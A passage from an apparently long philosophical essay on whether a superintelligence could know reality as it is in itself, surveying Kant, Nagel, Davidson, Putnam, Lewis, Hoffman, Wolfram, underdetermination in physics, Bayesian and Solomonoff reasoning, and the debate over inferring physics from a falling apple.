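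A superintelligence with perfect instruments would have the same problem. Kant writes that even the clearest possible perception would bring people no closer to things in themselves. He was arguing against Gottfried Leibniz and Christian Wolff, who had treated perception as a confused version of what pure thought grasps clearly.

Later mathematics and physics weakened the argument from geometry. Nineteenth-century mathematicians developed consistent geometries that break Euclid's rules, and general relativity uses one of them to describe gravity. Two rays of light from a distant quasar can pass on either side of a galaxy and meet again at the Earth. Each ray takes the straightest path available, yet together they enclose a space. Astronomers have observed this, so human minds had not settled the geometry in advance.

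Adolf Trendelenburg raised a different objection in the nineteenth century. Even if space is a form of human perception, things in themselves might be spatial as well. Kant says that they are not, but he also says that people know nothing about them. If Trendelenburg is right, people may already know something about reality in itself without being able to prove it.

### Receiving objects and creating them

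Kant calls a mind's direct contact with an object "intuition". Human intuition is sensible, meaning that an object must already exist and affect the senses. An intellectual intuition would need no senses, because the mind's own activity would bring its objects into existence. Kant thinks only God could have this kind of intuition, not a being that depends on something else for its existence. He doesn't claim to have proved that intellectual intuition is possible or that it is impossible.

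A superintelligence would clearly depend on input from the world. It would learn from cameras, instruments and text, which carry information about the world only because the world has affected them. Its data would have a format, such as a grid of pixels or a sequence of tokens, and its training would shape how it processed that data. Its basic format might not even be spatial. Kant allows that other beings could perceive in other ways, and says people can't judge whether all finite minds perceive in space and time as humans do. But a machine that perceived everything as, say, a network of causes would only perceive different appearances, not reality as it is in itself.

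A machine might come closest to intellectual intuition by running a simulated world whose laws it had chosen. It would know those laws without having to observe the world, but because of computational irreducibility, it would still have to run the simulation to find out most of what happened there. Its special knowledge would be limited to what it had made, and it would know the hardware running the simulation only through measurements.

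How discouraging this is depends on what Kant meant, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports very little agreement about that. Some readers think that by "things in themselves" he meant a separate set of objects. Others, such as Henry Allison, think he meant ordinary objects considered apart from the conditions under which people can know them. On Allison's reading, there is no second, hidden set of objects for a superintelligence to discover.

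### Nagel on stepping back

Nagel is more hopeful than Kant about getting closer to reality. In his 1979 Tanner Lectures, he describes objectivity as a method of understanding. To understand something more objectively, people step back from their view of it and form a new conception that includes the old view and explains how that view relates to the world.

For example, a cup of tea feels hot. People first realise that the feeling comes from the tea's effect on their bodies. They then notice that whatever causes the feeling also melts ice and makes mercury expand, and would do so even if nobody were there. Finally, they describe this cause as the motion of molecules. That description doesn't depend on how heat feels, so a creature with no sense of heat could understand it.

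A superintelligence could presumably take more of these steps. It might explain why human physics has the form it does, then explain its own first theories in the same way. But according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2019), Nagel thinks people can never fully detach themselves from their own natures. A machine would have the same difficulty, since it would have to use its current concepts and training to correct its earlier ones.

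Nagel also thinks an objective view always leaves something out. Bernard Williams's review in the London Review of Books, *A Passion for the Beyond*, quotes Nagel's remark that "reality is not just objective reality". A complete account of the molecules in the tea and of the drinker's brain might not convey what the tea tastes like. If tastes are part of reality, a mind could become more and more objective and still miss something every tea drinker knows.

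In his 1986 book *The View from Nowhere*, Nagel argues that people may be unable to conceive of some of reality. Like McGinn, he is a realist, but his position does not depend on finding an example of cognitive closure. Nagel points out that people with a permanent mental age of nine can't understand many things that other adults can. There could be beings whose mental abilities exceed those of ordinary adults by as much, and they might understand things that no ordinary human could.

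### Davidson on languages nobody could translate

The philosopher Donald Davidson doubts that we can make sense of a mind with completely different concepts. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, discusses the common idea that each mind or culture has a conceptual scheme, a system of concepts through which it views the world. His argument against total difference goes roughly like this:

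1. Two speakers have different conceptual schemes only if their languages can't be translated into each other.
2. An untranslatable language would count as having a scheme only if it organised the world or fitted the evidence.
3. Organising requires separate things to organise. Someone can arrange the shoes and shirts in a closet, but can't arrange the closet itself without them. A language that picked out separate things in familiar ways would be at least partly translatable.
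4. Fitting all possible evidence amounts to being true, so an alien scheme would have to be mostly true but untranslatable.
5. We have no grasp of what makes a sentence in another language true except by translating it. For example, we say that the German sentence "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white.
6. So we could never have good reason to say that something was a completely untranslatable scheme.

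Davidson imagines that people can translate Saturnian but not Plutonian, which Saturnians say they can translate. He asks how people would know that the Saturnians were translating anything, or that people had understood the Saturnians' claim correctly. The same doubt would arise if a modest-sized AI told people that it understood a much larger one.

People might have other evidence, such as new medicines that the larger AI had designed. But then they would know something about what it was trying to do and which facts it was using. Davidson could reply that they had begun to interpret the AI. I think he would be right, though they may never get any further.

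Davidson's argument is much weaker against the kind of superintelligence most writers imagine. Such a machine could speak perfect English and translate everything people say, but it would have concepts that people could not learn. Davidson sets aside cases where translation works better in one direction than the other. He also accepts that we can recognise local failures of translation when most of the translation succeeds. People could therefore have good reason to think that the machine had concepts they lacked.

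Davidson also has an argument about partial failures of translation. Someone who calls a ketch a yawl (a similar sailing boat) may have mistaken the boat or may use the word differently. To interpret anyone, we have to assume that they are right about most things, and when they still disagree with us, we have no rule for deciding whether their beliefs or their concepts differ. This makes it hard to say exactly what a superintelligence has that people lack, but it does not show that the superintelligence has nothing extra.

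### Nagel's reply

In *The View from Nowhere*, Nagel treats Davidson as an idealist, someone who thinks reality can't extend beyond what people could conceive. Nagel replies by imagining a world where nobody develops beyond a mental age of nine. One of its inhabitants, whom he calls Realist junior, wonders whether there are things that people like him could never understand. We know there are, so his thought makes sense and is true. Nagel thinks the same thought could be true of us.

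Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, finds this unconvincing because it only explains why Nagel's view is intuitive. Philosophers who reject that view know it is intuitive but think they have strong reasons to reject it, and Nagel does not answer those reasons.

Edward offers a better argument. A child who plays chess learns that one player could have forced checkmate in four moves. The child knows every concept in the explanation, such as king, move and checkmate, but can't follow it, even with demonstrations on the board. A superior mind might similarly state truths that combine familiar concepts in ways people can't understand. So even if every truth could be stated in a human language, some might be beyond human understanding. Edward concludes that Davidson's claim about translation doesn't make Davidson an idealist.

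Nagel pictures a world that has no point of view itself but that minds see from many. *Is Nagel Davidsonible?* challenges this picture with Davidson's argument against any division between the world and a scheme for viewing it. But even without that division, we could still move away from a particular viewpoint in steps, as Nagel describes. The molecular account of heat depends less on human skin than the feeling of heat does, even if no account is free of every viewpoint.

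### Putnam on counting objects

Hilary Putnam argues that there is no single complete description of the world for any mind to find. In *The Many Faces of Realism* (1987), he illustrates this with a world of three individuals. By the usual count, it contains three objects. But some logicians also count every combination of individuals as an object, so they would count seven (the three individuals, three pairs and one group of three).

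Putnam thinks that neither count is uniquely correct. People have to choose how to use the word "object" before the question has an answer. A superintelligence would have to choose as well, and nothing it could discover about the world would show that only one choice is correct.

A realist can reply that the two descriptions are translations of each other. "There is an object made of A and B" in one means "there are A and B" in the other. A mind that knew both descriptions and how to translate between them would not be missing anything. The example therefore seems to show only that someone could write down complete knowledge in more than one way.

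Putnam went further at the time with a view he called internal realism. He held, roughly, that a statement is true if people could justify it under good enough conditions for investigation. On this view, a superintelligence could not reach a reality beyond all possible justification, but it might investigate under much better conditions than ours. *Is Internal Realism a Philosophy of Scheme and Content* argues that the view depends on the idea of a conceptual scheme, which Davidson rejects. Putnam later gave up internal realism.

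### What things do and what they are

A mind might learn from science everything about how things behave and still not know what they are. The philosopher Rae Langton attributes this idea to Kant in *Kantian Humility* (1998). The *Critique of Pure Reason* holds that the outer senses reveal only relations, such as an object's position, its motion and the forces that move it. On Langton's reading, things in themselves are substances with intrinsic properties, which they have regardless of their relations to anything else, and we know only how these substances affect us and one another.

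This reading makes Kant's view easier to understand, but it is hard to reconcile with some of what he wrote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Kant denies that space is a relation between things in themselves. Langton replies that Kant means only relations fixed by the things' intrinsic properties.

David Lewis reaches a similar conclusion without relying on Kant. His argument in *Ramseyan Humility* (2009) works like this:

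1. Suppose physicists find a final theory, *T*, that names all the fundamental properties, such as mass and charge.
2. The theory identifies each property by its role in the laws, which is to say, by what it does.
3. We can therefore replace the names with variables. A theory *T*(mass, charge) becomes "there are properties *x* and *y* such that *T*(*x*, *y*)", which makes all the same predictions.
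4. Different properties could have played these roles. Mass and charge could even have swapped, so that each did what the other does now.
5. After such a swap, every observation would be the same. So no observation can tell anyone which property plays which role.

There are 3,628,800 ways to assign ten properties of the same type to ten roles, and every assignment would fit the evidence equally well.

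A larger mind would face the same barrier because a detector responds only to what a property does. A better detector would reveal more effects, and a machine with more memory could store a longer list of them, but the machine still couldn't determine which property was producing them. This did not trouble Lewis, who saw no reason to assume that he could know everything.

The swap is the most doubtful step. Many philosophers think that having a charge just means behaving as charged things do. If so, nothing could play the role of charge without being charge, and there is no further fact about charge to know.

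Consciousness may also be an exception. Bertrand Russell suggested that people know something of the intrinsic character of their own mental events because they experience them. If he was right, a conscious machine with other kinds of experience might know some intrinsic natures that humans don't, but a machine with no experiences would know less about intrinsic natures than a person does, however large it was.

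### Whether structure is all there is

Structural realists hold that science tells us about the structure of the world, meaning how things are related. John Worrall's 1989 example is the history of light. In the 1820s Augustin-Jean Fresnel thought that light was a vibration in a material called the ether. He worked out how much of it is reflected at a surface. When light travels from air straight into a material with refractive index *n*, the proportion reflected is

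((*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1))²

Ordinary glass has an *n* of about 1.5, so it reflects (0.5/2.5)², or 4 per cent. Maxwell's later theory describes light as electric and magnetic fields but gives the same equation. Physicists no longer believe in the ether, so Fresnel was wrong about what light is, but he was right about these relations.

In Worrall's version, as in Lewis's view, people may never know what lies behind the structure. James Ladyman and other philosophers think that nothing lies behind it. If they are right, Lewis's barrier is gone. People already know part of reality in itself, and a superintelligence that discovered more structure would know more of it. But many critics can't see how relations could exist without things that have natures of their own.

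In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman raised a serious problem for knowledge of pure structure. If any list of pairs counts as a relation, then any four things are related to each other in a ring. For example, we can define a relation that holds between a cup and a shoe, the shoe and a cat, the cat and the Moon, and the Moon and the cup. On that definition, learning that a structure exists means learning only how many things there are.

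To avoid this, structural realists have to say that the relations are physically real, for instance that changing one thing makes a difference to another. This claim goes beyond pure structure, but scientists can often test it by making the change. A superintelligence could test far more such relations, so this reply leaves it much room to do better than people.

### Hoffman's claim that fitness beats truth

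The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman thinks evolution has hidden even the structure of reality from us. In his interface theory, perception is like a computer's desktop. A file may appear as a blue square in the corner of the screen, but the file itself is not blue, square or in the corner. The icon helps people use the file without knowing about the computer's circuits. Hoffman thinks tables, and even space and time, are such icons.

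His main support is a theorem in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021), by Prakash, Stephens, Hoffman and colleagues. It compares two strategies for choosing between options. The "truth" strategy works out the most probable state of the world behind each option and chooses the option whose state has the higher payoff. The "fitness-only" strategy chooses the option with the higher average payoff.

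Suppose, for example, that an animal has to choose between a red patch and a green one:

| Patch | Most probable state | Other possible states | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 40% chance, worth 10 | 60% chance, worth 0 (two states, 30% each) | 4 |
| Green | 50% chance, worth 6 | 50% chance, worth 5 (two states, 25% each) | 5.5 |

The truth strategy compares 10 with 6 and chooses red. The fitness-only strategy compares 4 with 5.5 and chooses green, which is better on average. The theorem covers all possible ways of assigning payoffs and prior probabilities to the states. Under it, the fitness-only strategy drives the truth strategy to extinction with a probability of at least (*n* − 3)/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of different perceptions an animal can have. That minimum is 78 per cent for 10 perceptions and 99.8 per cent for 1,000.

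I think the theorem shows only that acting on a single best guess is a bad idea, which is much less than Hoffman claims. The truth strategy loses in the example because it throws away everything except its best guess. An animal that accurately represented all the probabilities, and then took the payoffs into account, would also choose green, so the theorem doesn't show that accurate information is a disadvantage.

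The theorem also gives equal weight to payoffs that jump about at random, whereas real payoffs often change smoothly with quantities such as distance or temperature. And it assumes that an animal's needs don't change. In *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (2022), Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues simulated evolution with many different goals and found that accurate perception had the advantage. An animal that needs water one day and salt the next does better to see what is there than to see only how good something is for drinking.

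Other critics say that Hoffman undermines his own argument, because his evidence for evolution comes from the perceptions he distrusts. He replies that the theorem depends only on the abstract logic of natural selection, and that evolution may have made people's reasoning more reliable than their perception. That answers the objection to the mathematics, but he still needs evidence that the theorem's assumptions fit real animals.

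### Whether training to predict would help

A machine trained to predict might seem to escape Hoffman's argument, since it doesn't need to find food or avoid predators. Language models are trained with a score that rewards accurate probabilities, the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to whatever came next. Suppose a particular word comes next 70 per cent of the time. A model gets its best average score by giving that word a probability of 70 per cent, which yields 0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3, or −0.61. If it gives 90 per cent instead, its average falls to −0.76.

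Training a machine to predict removes one reason for distortion, but it rewards only accuracy about the data. If two possible worlds would produce exactly the same data, telling them apart wouldn't improve the machine's predictions. The machine may also find a shortcut, as Vafa and colleagues' network did when it forecast orbits without learning Newton's law. Different AI models tend to develop similar internal representations, but this could be because they learned from similar data.

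A model that learns from human writing also starts with what people could perceive and cared to write about. Many developers then train their models further by rewarding helpful answers or completed tasks, and these rewards shape the models somewhat as evolutionary fitness shapes organisms. A machine with its own telescopes and particle detectors could depend less on human perception, but it would still know only about things that affected its instruments.

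### Wolfram on observers and the laws of physics

Wolfram thinks even the main laws of physics depend on what observers are like. In his account, everything that exists is part of the ruliad, and observers perceive only a tiny sample of it. In *What Ultimately Is There*, Wolfram (2026) argues that two facts about observers largely determine what they perceive. They can do only a limited amount of computation, and they take themselves to persist in time. He claims that any such observer must perceive general relativity, quantum mechanics and the second law of thermodynamics, which describes how disorder increases.

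His clearest example is the second law of thermodynamics. If all the air in a box starts in the left half, it soon spreads out. Each collision follows exact rules, so an observer with unlimited computing power could work backwards from the molecules' positions and velocities to the starting arrangement, and would see no increase in randomness. People can't do this, so to them the air looks more and more disordered.

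A superintelligence couldn't track individual air molecules for long either. Each collision makes a small error in a molecule's path roughly 100 times as large, so predicting the path through each collision requires two more decimal digits of accuracy at the start. An air molecule collides about 7 billion times a second, so tracking it for one second would require about 14 billion extra digits. Quantum mechanics rules out measurements anywhere near that precise. Any machine made of matter would therefore be a bounded observer, and would find the second law of thermodynamics as useful as people do.

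Wolfram therefore expects that larger brains of the same kind as ours would perceive the same core laws, though they might notice many more regularities. From experiments with image-generating AI, he estimates that familiar human concepts cover as little as 10⁻⁶⁰⁰ of the possibilities inside the network. A very different observer might perceive different laws. He thinks translation between any two observers is possible in principle but could take an immense amount of computation.

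Wolfram also connects objective reality with the number of observers. People can treat their experiences as views of one world because billions of similar observers largely agree. A giant mind with no others like it would lack this check, though it could compare the results of its separate instruments or modules.

Like Kant's, this account makes the laws of nature depend partly on the observer. But Kant thought people could know nothing about what lies beneath appearances, whereas Wolfram says it is the ruliad. His evidence for that hypothesis comes from bounded observers. He also says some details of the derivations are still missing, and that he doesn't yet know why space appears to have three dimensions. The argument about the second law is much stronger than the rest because it doesn't depend on the ruliad.

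### Which readings leave room for a larger mind

The answer for a superintelligence depends on what "reality as it is" means:

| Reading | Could a larger mind do better than people? |
|---|---|
| Things in themselves, as Kant describes them | No, because objects would still have to affect it |
| Intrinsic natures behind physical roles | Not by being larger, though new kinds of experience might help |
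| The one complete description of the world | No, if Putnam is right that there isn't one; otherwise it could get closer |
| The world's physical structure | Yes, by discovering and testing more relations |
| A view that depends less on any one viewpoint | Yes, by degrees |

The first two readings define reality as something no amount of evidence could reveal, so more memory and speed can't help. The last two fit better with what scientists do. Astronomers learned to subtract the Earth's motion from the apparent motion of the planets, and a superintelligence could try to subtract the effects of its sensors, format and training in the same way. It could correct only for the effects it noticed, but it might notice many that people never would.

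## Why more thinking may not show which theory is true

Even if a superintelligence corrected for the effects of its sensors and training, it could be left with two or more incompatible theories that fit its observations equally well. Philosophers call this underdetermination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives an example in which someone spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. We can rule out six oranges, which would cost $12, but she could have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. We can't work out which she bought by doing more arithmetic, so we would have to look in the bag.

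### Duhem and Quine on failed predictions

In the early twentieth century, the physicist Pierre Duhem argued that no experiment tests a hypothesis on its own. To get a prediction, a physicist also has to make assumptions about the instruments and the surroundings. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or any of these assumptions could be wrong.

Nineteenth-century astronomers found that Uranus did not follow the orbit they had calculated from Newton's theory. They kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit didn't fit either, they looked for another unknown planet, which they called Vulcan, between Mercury and the Sun. There is no such planet. This time Newton's theory was wrong, and general relativity later explained the orbit.

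Duhem also pointed out that disproving one theory does not prove its rival. Physicists had treated light as either a stream of particles or a wave, but disproving the particle theory would prove the wave theory only if light had to be one or the other. Quantum theory later described light in a way that fits neither picture.

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended Duhem's argument to all knowledge. Someone who believes there are brick houses on Elm Street, but sees none, can give up the belief, or she can decide that she is on the wrong street or even hallucinating. Larry Laudan replied that not all possible responses are reasonable, and that ordinary standards of good reasoning rule out most of them. But Quine thought people could revise those standards too. A superintelligence would also have to start from some standards of reasoning, and it could not test all of them at once.

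### Van Fraassen on observable things

Newton's laws give the same predictions whether the whole universe is at rest or moving at a constant velocity. Newton believed it was at rest, but by his own theory no observation could show this. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen used this example in his 1980 book *The Scientific Image* to defend constructive empiricism, the view that science aims at theories that are right about everything observable. Scientists can then accept a theory without believing its claims about unobservable things. A chemist, for example, could use atomic theory to design a drug without believing in atoms. On this view, a superintelligence's excellent predictions would support its theories only as accounts of what can be observed.

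One problem is where to draw the line between observable and unobservable things. Van Fraassen counts something as observable if people could perceive it with their unaided senses. The philosopher Paul Churchland objected by imagining beings with electron microscopes for eyes, who would presumably count viruses as observable. A machine wired directly to its instruments would raise the same difficulty.

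Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argue that two theories with the same observable consequences today may have different ones later, because new instruments change what scientists can observe. They add that one of the two may have better support even now, for example because it follows from a more general theory that other evidence supports.

The philosopher Kyle Stanford, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, points out that Newton's example is also easy to deal with, since a physicist can drop the claim that the universe is at rest and lose nothing. This is harder to do with quantum mechanics, because its interpretations differ on what the world contains.

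### Rival accounts of quantum mechanics

In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a superposition of several places until someone measures where it is. Physicists have proposed several accounts of what is really going on:

- In Bohmian mechanics, the particle always has a definite position, and a wave guides it.
- In the many-worlds interpretation, every possible result occurs, each in its own branch of the universe.
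- In collapse theories, superpositions end by themselves at random times.

Scientific American's *Physicists Can't Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* reports that the journal *Nature* surveyed more than 1,100 researchers in 2025. The most popular choice, with 36 per cent, was the Copenhagen interpretation, a practical approach that describes little of what happens between measurements. Many-worlds got 15 per cent, Bohmian mechanics 7 per cent and collapse theories 4 per cent. Only 24 per cent of respondents thought their favourite interpretation was correct.

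Experiments can test collapse theories. In the best-known theory, each particle collapses on average 10⁻¹⁶ times per second, according to *An Introduction to the Foundations and Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (2026). That is about once every 300 million years, so nobody notices it in single particles. But a gram of matter contains about 6 × 10²³ protons and neutrons, so about 60 million of them collapse every second, and one collapse is enough to end a superposition of the whole object.

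A related theory predicts that the collapses make matter give off faint X-rays. Aprile, Aalbers and colleagues looked for these X-rays with 5.9 tonnes of liquid xenon under a mountain in Italy (*Challenging Spontaneous Quantum Collapse with XENONnT*, 2025). They excluded parameter values in the originally proposed range for the first time. Their analysis assumed that the random noise behind the collapses is equally strong at all frequencies. A defender of the theory could still change that assumption, as Duhem would have expected.

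Wallace (2022), in *The sky is blue, and other reasons quantum mechanics is not underdetermined*, denies that the three accounts are equally successful. Bohmian and collapse theories work for slow particles, but nobody has extended them to reproduce most of the results of quantum field theory, which physicists need for anything involving light, including the scattering of sunlight that makes the sky blue. Opponents reply that these are unfinished research programmes. Wallace agrees, but thinks a theory that people hope to develop is not yet a rival.

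This is a strong objection to treating quantum mechanics as a settled example of underdetermination. But it is less reassuring about a superintelligence, which might be able to finish those programmes. If it produced a Bohmian theory that matched all the results of quantum field theory, its extra thinking would have created the underdetermination that Wallace says does not exist.

A superintelligence could also take part in the experiments. In the Wigner's friend thought experiment, one observer measures a particle while a second treats the first observer and the particle together as a quantum system. Nobody can control a human precisely enough to do this, but *A strong no-go theorem on the Wigner's friend paradox* (2019) suggests that an AI running inside a large quantum computer could play the friend. Laux (2026), in *Extended Wigner's Friend Scenarios with Agent-like Observers on Quantum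 Computers*, tried this with very simple programs and found the correlations that quantum mechanics predicts. If such programs count as observers, the correlations conflict with assuming both that an observed event is a fact for everyone and that a choice can influence only events that light from it could reach. The correlations don't show which assumption is false, so they don't rule out many-worlds, which rejects the first, or Bohmian mechanics, which rejects the second.

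### What Bayes' rule leaves unchanged

Bayes' rule shows why extra computing power does not help when two theories make the same predictions. It describes how to revise the probability of a theory in the light of data. The probability before the data is the prior, and the probability afterwards is the posterior. For theories A and B and data D,

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(D | A) / P(D | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

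If both theories give the data the same probability, the term in the first brackets is 1, so the ratio of the posteriors equals the ratio of the priors.

Suppose a mind starts with three theories, giving A a prior of 50 per cent and B and C 25 per cent each. It then does an experiment and gets a result that had a probability of 90 per cent under A and B, but 10 per cent under C. Multiplying each prior by the matching probability gives 0.45, 0.225 and 0.025. Dividing each of these by their sum, 0.7, gives the posteriors.

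| Theory | Prior | After one result | After ten such results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| B | 25% | 32.1% | 33.3% |
| C | 25% | 3.6% | about 1 in 10 billion |

The evidence practically eliminates C, but A stays exactly twice as probable as B. No number of further results of this kind would change that ratio, and neither would any amount of thinking about them.

This assumes that the mind has already worked out what each theory predicts. Thinking can show that two theories that seemed equivalent make different predictions. In 1964, the physicist John Bell considered theories in which particles carry hidden properties that fix the results of measurements, and in which no influence travels faster than light. He proved that such theories can't match all the predictions of quantum mechanics. In a later version of his argument, a certain combination of correlations can't exceed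 2 in these theories, while quantum mechanics allows up to 2√2 (about 2.83). Experimenters have since measured values above 2.

A superintelligence might discover many tests like Bell's, but somebody would still have to carry them out. Suppose it found an experiment whose observed result had a probability of 90 per cent under A and 60 per cent under B. Each such result would multiply the odds in favour of A by 1.5, so ten of them would raise the odds from 2:1 to about 115:1.

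### Theories nobody has thought of

Kyle Stanford thinks the larger problem is theories that nobody has conceived of yet. When Newton's theory became dominant, the available evidence also fitted general relativity, which makes almost identical predictions for most planets. Nobody could prefer general relativity because nobody had thought of it. Stanford argues that this has happened repeatedly, for example when Descartes's mechanics replaced Aristotle's and when Newton's replaced Descartes's. He concludes that today's best theories probably also have good alternatives that nobody has thought of.

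The history is only fallible evidence, as Stanford says. Far more people are looking for alternative theories now than in Newton's day, so past failures to find them may be a poor guide. But modern physicists are trained in much the same theories, which could lead them to miss the same possibilities.

The calculation with Bayes' rule treated A, B and C as the only possibilities, so it left no probability for unconceived theories. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which uses Bayesian methods to assess whether AI systems are conscious, considers reserving some probability for an unknown theory. Its researchers decided against this, partly because they did not know what prior to give it. If we reserved 20 per cent for an unknown theory after the ten results above, A would fall to 53 per cent and B to 27 per cent. But we have no evidence that 20 per cent is the right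 number, and nobody can calculate what an unknown theory predicts.

A superintelligence should do better than human scientists here. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (2026) argues that an AI could try old, abandoned mathematical approaches on current problems far more thoroughly than any scientist could. It would also not favor a school of thought out of national loyalty. But an AI trained on published science might inherit some of scientists' blind spots.

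The extra theories would then compete with one another. Suppose someone measures a quantity at times 0, 1 and 2 and gets 0, 1 and 4. A person would probably guess the formula *x*². But *x*² + *cx*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2) also fits for any number *c*, because the added term is zero at all three times. At time 3 the formula gives 9 + 6*c*, so a fourth measurement would determine *c*. Someone could then add a term that is zero at all four times, and so on. A mind that noticed all these formulas would have good reason to be less confident in *x*² than the person was.

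Having many rival theories is not in itself a serious obstacle. Ten yes-or-no experiments can distinguish up to 1,024 theories, and 20 can distinguish about a million, as long as the theories predict different results. But no number of experiments can distinguish theories that predict the same result for every experiment.

Several superintelligences could not settle the matter by agreeing, either. In *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025) trained neural networks from different random starting points on simulated mechanics problems. On the simplest problems, more than 90 per cent of the networks learned something close to the Hamiltonian description, which is based on the sum of kinetic and potential energy. When the researchers added harder problems, most networks switched to a Lagrangian description, which in ordinary mechanics uses the difference between the two energies.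 Physicists regard both descriptions as correct. The networks switched partly because the data came in coordinates that suit the Lagrangian form, so their agreement was partly a result of how the researchers had presented the data.

### How much a falling apple reveals

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that people greatly underestimate what a mind could learn from a few observations. In his short story *That Alien Message* (2008), stars flicker in a pattern that reaches Earth at one bit per second. People who are on average much more intelligent than real humans study the first 4,194,304 bits for ten years. They work out that the message may be a picture of objects in a world with five spatial dimensions, and eventually they learn enough to take control of the aliens' world.

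Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence with a webcam would invent general relativity as a hypothesis, though perhaps not its leading one, by the third frame of a falling apple. He accepts that one bit of data can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. Even under this limit, 500 bits could in principle pick out one theory from 2⁵⁰⁰, and a single uncompressed webcam image of 640 by 480 pixels contains more than 7 million bits.

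Most of those bits carry no information about gravity, though. In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), a computational physicist who writes as titotal argues that the apple gives little reason to believe even Newton's theory. In a video of two falling apples, both speed up towards the ground, and neither visibly moves towards the other. Two 0.1-kilogram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, and a gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times as hard. In ten seconds, the attraction would move each apple about 1.3 nanometres, roughly the width of a dozen atoms.

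Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s. He used lead balls of about 160 kilograms and a very sensitive balance, all shielded from moving air. titotal argues that nobody gets such data by accident. The essay's pictures of an apple and some grass were generated by software that used neither Newton's theory nor Einstein's, so a machine that confidently inferred general relativity from them would have been wrong about the world that produced them.

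One commenter replied that general relativity predicts almost exactly the same formula as Newton's theory for everyday objects, so confirming the formula would favour neither theory. Which one seemed more likely would depend on the priors, as with A and B above. The commenter is right, but the point supports only Yudkowsky's weaker claim. A superintelligence could well come up with general relativity as a piece of mathematics and keep it on its list of possible theories, but the apple would give it hardly any reason to rank the theory higher.

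The people in Yudkowsky's story also need more data. The first message leaves them with two main theories, and they can reject one only when a second message arrives ten years later. After the third message, they have to make a major change to the surviving theory.

### Experiments that need time and energy

Sometimes the data already exist and only the idea is missing. Astronomers had known about the problem with Mercury's orbit since 1859, but general relativity did not explain it until 1915. A superintelligence might have saved most of those 56 years. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) proposes testing this ability by giving an AI all the scientific data available up to 1905 and seeing whether it discovers special relativity.

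In other cases the data don't exist and are very hard to get. Many physicists expect both gravity and quantum mechanics to be important at the Planck energy, about 1.2 × 10²⁸ electronvolts. The most powerful collider, the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, has reached 1.36 × 10¹³ electronvolts. The Planck energy is about 900 trillion times higher.

The difficulty is putting the Planck energy into a single collision between two particles. The amount of energy is only about 2 billion joules, roughly what a car's full tank of petrol contains. But in a circular collider with magnets of a given strength, the collision energy grows in proportion to the size of the ring. The existing ring is 27 kilometres around, so one that reached the Planck energy would have to be about 2,500 light years around. This estimate ignores the energy that protons radiate as they travel in a circle, which would be enormous.

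A clever test can sometimes do the job of a more powerful collider. In some theories of quantum gravity, high-energy and low-energy light travel at very slightly different speeds. Over a long enough distance, even a tiny difference in speed would add up to a measurable delay. In 2009, astronomers reported that light of very different energies from an explosion about 7 billion light years away had reached the Earth within about a second of each other, which ruled out some of those theories. A superintelligence might find many more such tests, but there may not be one for every question.

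Designing the experiment also takes work. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes robot scientists that chose their own experiments, but only from actions and measurements that people had specified. A superintelligence could presumably invent new kinds of measurement, but it would still have to build the instruments and wait for results. Aprile and colleagues searched for X-rays using data collected over four months. Ten detectors like theirs could have collected as much data in under two weeks, but would have needed ten times as much xenon.

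### Whether simplicity can decide

If two theories fit the data equally well, a mind could prefer the simpler one. Carrier notes in *Underdetermination as an Epistemological Test Tube* that scientists do choose between such theories, and that their choices show what they value besides agreement with the data.

The mathematician Ray Solomonoff made simplicity precise in the 1960s. In his approach, each theory is a computer program that predicts the data, and a program *L* bits long gets a prior weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the weight. If theory A takes 500 bits and theory B takes 510, A starts out 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as probable. If both theories fit the data equally well, this ratio doesn't change, and a mind that accepted the prior would be almost certain of A. More thinking could also help, because the mind might find a shorter program for one of the theories.

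But the length of a program depends on the programming language. In another language, A might take 530 bits and B only 505, which would make B about 34 million times as probable. Similarly, titotal thinks Newton's theory is simpler than Einstein's because it takes fewer symbols and is easier to compute with, but commenters on titotal's essay replied that Einstein's main equation is also very short for someone who already treats the geometry of curved spaces as basic.

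The choice of language matters only to a limited extent. A program written in the second language will run in the first if it is preceded by an interpreter, a program that carries out the second language's instructions. A theory's shortest program in the first language can therefore exceed its shortest program in the second by at most the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every theory. In very compact languages, an interpreter can be as short as about 200 bits.

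Suppose the choice of language gives B an unfair advantage of 200 bits, or a factor of 2²⁰⁰. If the theories predict different results, enough data favouring A can cancel this advantage. If each result favours A by a factor of 1.5, as in the earlier example, it takes about 340 results, and scientists often have far more data than that. But if A and B predict exactly the same results, no amount of data will cancel the advantage, and the choice of language may decide which theory the mind believes.

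The program also has to produce the data as the machine receives them, such as the pixels of a webcam image. It therefore has to describe the camera, the apple and the light as well as the laws of physics. Another commenter on titotal's essay argued that these descriptions would be much longer than the laws, so the shortest program might contain the wrong laws if that made the other descriptions shorter.

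Simple theories have often gone on to make successful predictions, which is a good reason to prefer them when later experiments could prove the choice wrong. But if two theories agree about every possible observation, nobody can check whether the simpler one is true, so the past success of simple theories is much weaker evidence for it.

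## What existing AI systems have shown about new understanding

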